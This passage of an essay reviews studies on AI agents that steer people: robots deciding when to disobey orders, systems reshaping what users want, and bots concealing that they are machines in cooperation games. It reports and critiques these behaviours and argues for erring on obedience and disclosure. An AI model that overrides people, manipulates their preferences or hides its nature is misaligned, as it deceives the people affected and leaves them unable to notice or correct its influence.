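Suppose the person wants coffee after a bad night, but the robot has no information about how they slept. It will confidently bring tea on the mornings when they want coffee. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of gap by leaving out some features the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore give the robot too many features to consider rather than too few.

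The paper also proposes a way to check whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders, say, and looks for preferences that would make sense of each one separately. With the right features in its model, it can nearly always find them. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, the check reduced the harm from missing features and did almost no harm when none were missing.

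The robot would not catch every error. The simulated people made random mistakes, so the results don't cover someone who keeps giving the same poor order because of a false belief. For example, a robot that has inferred that the onion-picker likes onions would treat all of their orders as sensible.

The soup example shows how little a robot gains from overconfidence. If it estimates a 97 percent chance of a mistake, it expects 1.79 points from steering at once and 1.74 from asking first, so it skips the question to gain 0.05 points. If the true chance is 70 percent, steering at once earns −0.1 points on average, 1.3 fewer than asking first would have earned. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

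Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a robot serves people better by disobeying them and overriding their mistakes, then the robot that serves an irrational person best would take control away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann's own definition of overriding someone doesn't fully prevent this, because it doesn't include a person's right to decide for themselves.

### Goals that change because of the steering

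All these calculations treat the partner's goal as fixed, so the robot only has to discover it. But someone who wants onion soup may come to prefer tomato after a month with a robot that keeps putting tomatoes in front of them, and will then say they are happy if the robot asks.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what a machine should aim for when its actions can change what people want. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one counts as +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds, so it does better by converting him than by leaving him alone, even though the original Bob would have objected.

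Judging everything by what people want at the start can lock them into preferences they would otherwise have outgrown and leave them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that judged by his initial wish would keep encouraging him to write. Judging by what people want at the end is even riskier, because it leaves the machine free to change what they want.

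The paper compares eight possible aims and finds that each either allows influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the machine can hardly act. The most careful one permits a policy only if every version of the person, before and after, would rate it at least as highly as the machine doing nothing. Telling a cook about the tomato bonus should usually pass, because a cook who wants points loses nothing by their old standards and gains by their new ones. Wearing down someone's taste for onion soup would fail, because their original self would object. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

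To apply such a test, designers need to know how people's preferences would have developed without the machine. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from that course, but assume the course is known. Designers could estimate it with the kind of comparison group used to measure an agent's effect on skill. If a third of the people who cooked without the robot also came to prefer tomato soup, designers could not attribute that share of the change to the robot.

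## Whether people are told, and when help becomes control

A cook knows that a robot is trying to influence them if it tells them about the tomato bonus, but may never suspect it if they find the tomatoes closer than usual. Designers have a reason to prefer the silent method if people respond badly to being steered, or simply to dealing with a machine.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a machine can gain by hiding that it is a machine. The paper's example was Google Duplex, a phone assistant that said "um" and "ah" and could pass for a person when it booked a table. Critics called this deceitful and wanted such machines to identify themselves at the start of a call.

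### What the word "bot" costs

The 698 participants, recruited online, each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if both defect.

About half the participants played with a person and the rest with a bot. The researchers told some people in each group the truth about their partner and lied to the others. The bot used a learning program called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

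Overall, people cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with humans. Believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. If this penalty was the same for both kinds of partner, the averages split up roughly as follows:

| Real partner | What the researchers said | Participants | Estimated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 170 | 46% |
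| Human | Bot | 180 | 36% |
| Bot | Human | 160 | 51% |
| Bot | Bot | 188 | 41% |

People therefore cooperated more with a bot posing as a human than with a human identified as one, and less with a bot identified as a bot. A drop of ten percentage points means about five fewer cooperative choices in a 50-round game. By the end, identified bots got as much cooperation as humans did, but only because cooperation between humans had declined.

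The label made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, people cooperated less with a supposed bot even if it had cooperated with them, and the gap remained after 50 rounds. The bot, S++, starts with its expected payoff set to that of mutual cooperation and lowers it when it earns less, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. This expected payoff fell further when people knew it was a bot, so some of the lost cooperation may have come from the bot's response to people's reluctance.

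Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to fix this by telling another 190 people that their partner was a bot but that they would probably do better if they treated it like a human. These people behaved much like those who were told only that it was a bot.

The experiment checked whether people remembered what they had been told about their partner, not whether they believed it. If some people suspected that their "human" partner was a bot, the real drop from knowing is larger than ten points. But people weren't told what the bot was trying to do. When HERB gave a concrete reason for turning the table its way, people became more likely to adapt. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest testing fuller descriptions, for example of a bot's tendency to cooperate. They also note that people may find some things, such as giving negative feedback, easier when they know their partner is a machine.

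### Three bots in a colouring puzzle

People can profit from cheating a partner in the prisoner's dilemma. Disclosure may do less harm when everyone on a team wants the same result, as in the experiment in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017). Players in networks of 20 had five minutes to choose among three colours so that nobody matched a neighbour, and they could see only their own neighbours. Everyone earned a bonus of up to $3, which shrank the longer the group took.

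Groups often get stuck in this game. Someone with one green, one orange and one purple neighbour will match one of them whatever they choose. A neighbour has to change colour to resolve the conflict, but that neighbour may already have the best colour from their own point of view. A player who makes an apparently bad choice can get the group unstuck.

In most of the games, the researchers replaced three people with bots. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its colour if that was already the least common. Some bots also chose at random 10 or 30 percent of the time. At 10 percent, a bot would go against its own rule about once every 22 seconds. The supplement to *Locally noisy autonomous agents* lists the results for every version, including these:

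| Bots in the network | Games solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | 232.4 s |
| Best-connected positions, never random | 12 of 20 | 170.6 s |
| Best-connected positions, 10% random | 17 of 20 | 103.1 s |
| Best-connected positions, 30% random | 10 of 20 | 298.1 s |
| Least-connected positions, 30% random | 14 of 20 | 70.6 s |

Only groups with the bots in the third row did significantly better than people alone (*p* = 0.015). That was the best of nine comparisons, so the *p*-value overstates the evidence. The last row has an even lower median, although fewer of those groups finished, which shows how much medians over 20 games can vary.

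The bots also changed how people played. With the 10 percent bots, the best-connected people made more unusual choices and those at the edges of the network made fewer. Deadlocks became shorter even between people who had no direct link to a bot.

Shirado and Christakis didn't tell these players about the bots. In a further experiment, 340 people knew about the bots and saw the letter "B" on any neighbour that was one. Their groups took 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 for the groups with hidden bots. (The supplement calls both figures means, but the second is a median, so the first probably is too.) The difference was not significant, and Shirado and Christakis conclude that the bots worked just as well when people knew about them. That conclusion is too strong, because an experiment with 20 games on each side could easily miss a real delay of 50 seconds.

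Even so, disclosure seems to do less harm in the colouring game than in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because nobody could gain by exploiting a bot. Most of the teams in the earlier cases also shared a goal, so the colouring game is probably the better guide to how disclosure would affect them.

### A planner that suggests links

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that observes a cooperation game without playing. Sixteen people play for 15 rounds, and the planner recommends which of them should make or break links. A player who cooperates pays 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives 0.10. Players see the recommendations that concern them and can accept or reject each one.

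The planner learned from games with simulated players and was then tested in an experiment with 768 people in 48 groups. On average, 69.5 percent of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, cooperation had risen to 77.7 percent with the planner, but had fallen to 61.2 percent with a simple rule that put cooperators together, 57.0 percent with random recommendations and 42.8 percent when the links never changed.

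Earlier methods mostly separated cooperators from defectors. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4 to 79.4 percent. The planner instead moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. A small neighbourhood reduces both the temptation to defect and the harm to others. Someone with eight neighbours saves 0.40 by defecting and costs them 0.80, while someone with two saves 0.10 and costs them 0.20. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so the planner didn't work by making defection unprofitable.

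People who can reject a recommendation have real control over their own links, but a suggestion to drop one neighbour doesn't show them the pattern the planner is building across the group. Designers could reveal more by publishing the planner's rules. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes how to turn the policy of a similar planner, studied only in simulation, into readable rules based on the available resources and each player's number of links.

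### An AI that does most of the talking

An agent can also change a group without any plan to steer it. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, July 2026) compared 17 groups of three undergraduates with 16 groups of two undergraduates and an AI. Each group had 18 minutes to discuss by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, played a fellow group member called "Clever Lamarr".

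According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI contributed the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students in those groups also responded less to each other than students in all-human groups did. Their average score for picking up on others' contributions was about a third lower (0.065 versus 0.098), as was their score for having others pick up on theirs (0.068 versus 0.099).

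Students with an AI teammate felt less sure that everyone had an equal voice. They also rated their sense of belonging lower (4.58 compared with 5.27), although this difference was borderline significant. The more the AI dominated the discussion, the less valued students felt (a correlation of −0.52). With only 16 groups, the true correlation could be from about zero to −0.8.

The biggest problem is that the groups with an AI had two students and the others had three. A student with one human partner has fewer people to respond to, so the AI may not be the only reason for the lower scores. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, also notes that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its dominance made students feel less valued. He adds that the study has no strong measure of how good the decisions were, so the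 AI may have improved them, made them worse or had no effect.

Other research is mixed. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) found that a GPT-4 teammate tended to lead group decisions in a socially detached way. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people talked less in teams with an AI than in all-human teams, while the AI talked more than its human teammates. But in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, people who worked with AI reported more positive emotions. They used the AI as a tool for developing products, which may feel very different from sharing a group chat with it.

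### Noticing the influence and minding it

People can resent an agent's behaviour without knowing it comes from an agent. In the colouring game, players became less satisfied with their neighbours as the hidden bots became more random. They preferred bots that never chose at random, although slightly random ones helped them more. By contrast, most drivers who met the car that honked and blocked the bridge considered its driving fair, even though its retaliation was obvious.

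Robots and AI agents can also influence people without their noticing. People who pushed the table with Mörtl and colleagues' robot usually didn't consciously notice that it gradually changed roles. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that AI personas changed how teams worked without people detecting them.

Researchers need to measure awareness and resentment separately, and the order of the questions matters. They could first ask people what they noticed about their partner, without mentioning AI, and then whether the partner seemed to be trying to change what they did. Researchers should explain the steering and ask how people feel about it only after those questions.

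If people don't complain about steering they haven't noticed, that doesn't mean they consent to it. Suppose 20 of 100 participants notice the steering and 10 of them resent it. After researchers explain the steering to everyone, 40 of the other 80 object too. A survey taken before the explanation would show 10 percent resentment, even though half of the participants object once they know.

### Four tests

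Four questions help to tell help from control.

Someone can know that their partner is a machine without knowing that it is trying to change their behaviour, or why. In the colouring game, for example, players who saw a "B" knew which neighbours were bots, but not that the bots sometimes chose at random.

One test is whether the person can refuse and have the agent give way. HERB gave way to people who kept pushing, while the fixed robot left the table stuck until people gave in. An agent can also penalize refusal, as S++ does when it punishes people who keep defecting. A reasonable standard is that someone who refuses should end up no worse off than if the agent had not been there. People can't refuse influence they don't know about, so an agent that hides its steering will usually fail this test as well.

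Whether steering helps people depends on whose measure of success it improves. The car that slowed drivers down was successful when the driver lost points. In a group, an average can hide such a loss. If a planner's choices give 15 people 2 more points each but one person loses 10, the average rises by 1.25 points, yet that person has good reason to object. One remedy is to let the group judge. *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2023) describes an attempt to train an agent to design an economic system that groups of people would prefer. Even then, the agent should not be able to raise its score by changing what people prefer.

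Would the effect survive disclosure? Researchers can estimate this by running the experiment with and without disclosure:

share that survives = (result with disclosure − result without the agent) / (result with a hidden agent − result without the agent).

In the colouring game this is (153.4 − 232.4) / (103.1 − 232.4), or about 61 percent, though the estimate is very uncertain. In the prisoner's dilemma, using the estimates above and an honest human partner as the baseline, it is (41 − 46) / (51 − 46), or −100 percent, because disclosure left people cooperating less than they would have with a human.

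| | Bot in the prisoner's dilemma | Bots in the colouring game | Link planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person know? | Only if the researchers told the truth | Not in the main experiment | They see the recommendations |
| Can they refuse? | Yes, but the bot may punish them | They can choose any colour, but can't stop the bots' random moves | Yes, each recommendation |
| Whose success improves? | People who cooperated more also earned more | Everyone's, through the shared bonus | The group's, with little inequality |
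| Does the effect survive disclosure? | No | Probably in part | The recommendations were never hidden |

An agent can pass one test and fail another badly. For example, an open threat can still work after disclosure. An effect may also disappear after disclosure because people dislike bots, rather than because they object to what this one is doing. To tell these two reasons apart, researchers would have to vary what they disclose.

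### The case for keeping quiet

The colouring game is about as strong a case for secrecy as any real experiment could provide. Everyone wanted the same result, the most successful bots helped groups reach it in less than half the time, and players could still choose whatever colour they liked. If labels do slow a group down by 50 seconds, and the bonus shrinks evenly over the five minutes, disclosure costs every player 50 cents. People can't easily avoid this kind of loss by deciding to ignore the label, since advice to treat the bot like a human made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

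Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say that the people affected must make this choice. A bot can't ask for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so they suggest that people could agree in advance on a policy that lets machines hide what they are in some situations. They compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where the jury can't see who is playing, but acknowledge that the comparison has limits. The screen makes hiring both fairer and better, and the jury knows it is there, whereas a hidden bot may sacrifice respect and dignity for efficiency.

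An agreement of this kind may not deliver the benefit, because people who know that any partner might be a bot may become warier of everyone. Suppose half of all partners are bots, and this uncertainty makes people cooperate five percentage points less with every partner, which is half the full penalty. Using the estimates above, cooperation would then be 46 percent with bots and 41 percent with humans. Honest labels would reverse those figures, so the average is 43.5 percent either way. Whatever the share of bots, as long as wariness grows in proportion to suspicion, the policy only shifts part of the penalty from bots to humans. It would raise average cooperation only if people agreed to it and then mostly forgot about it, which would make their agreement less meaningful.

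Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Shirado and Christakis knew that one version of their bots helped because they had compared nine versions with groups of people alone. The other eight brought no significant improvement. A team that didn't know it was working with one of those eight couldn't complain about the bots, and might blame its human members for the bots' strange choices. Designers claim that hidden steering helps everyone, but secrecy prevents the people best placed to dispute that claim from doing so.

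In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to the prisoner's dilemma study by arguing that in most situations people have a right to know when they are dealing with a bot, or at least when the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that contact with other people has benefits that are hard to quantify and easy to lose in the pursuit of efficiency. The narrower version of his rule might allow undisclosed bots in a five-minute colouring game, but it would rule out a bot posing as a human teammate at work.

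Designers might also reduce the performance lost to disclosure by explaining what an agent does. One player who could see the bots in the colouring game realised that changing colour more often would help them resolve conflicts elsewhere in the network. The researchers could have told everyone this at the start. An experiment could test whether the explanation recovers the lost 50 seconds by comparing three groups: one told nothing about the bots, one shown only the labels, and one shown the labels and told why the bots sometimes choose at random.
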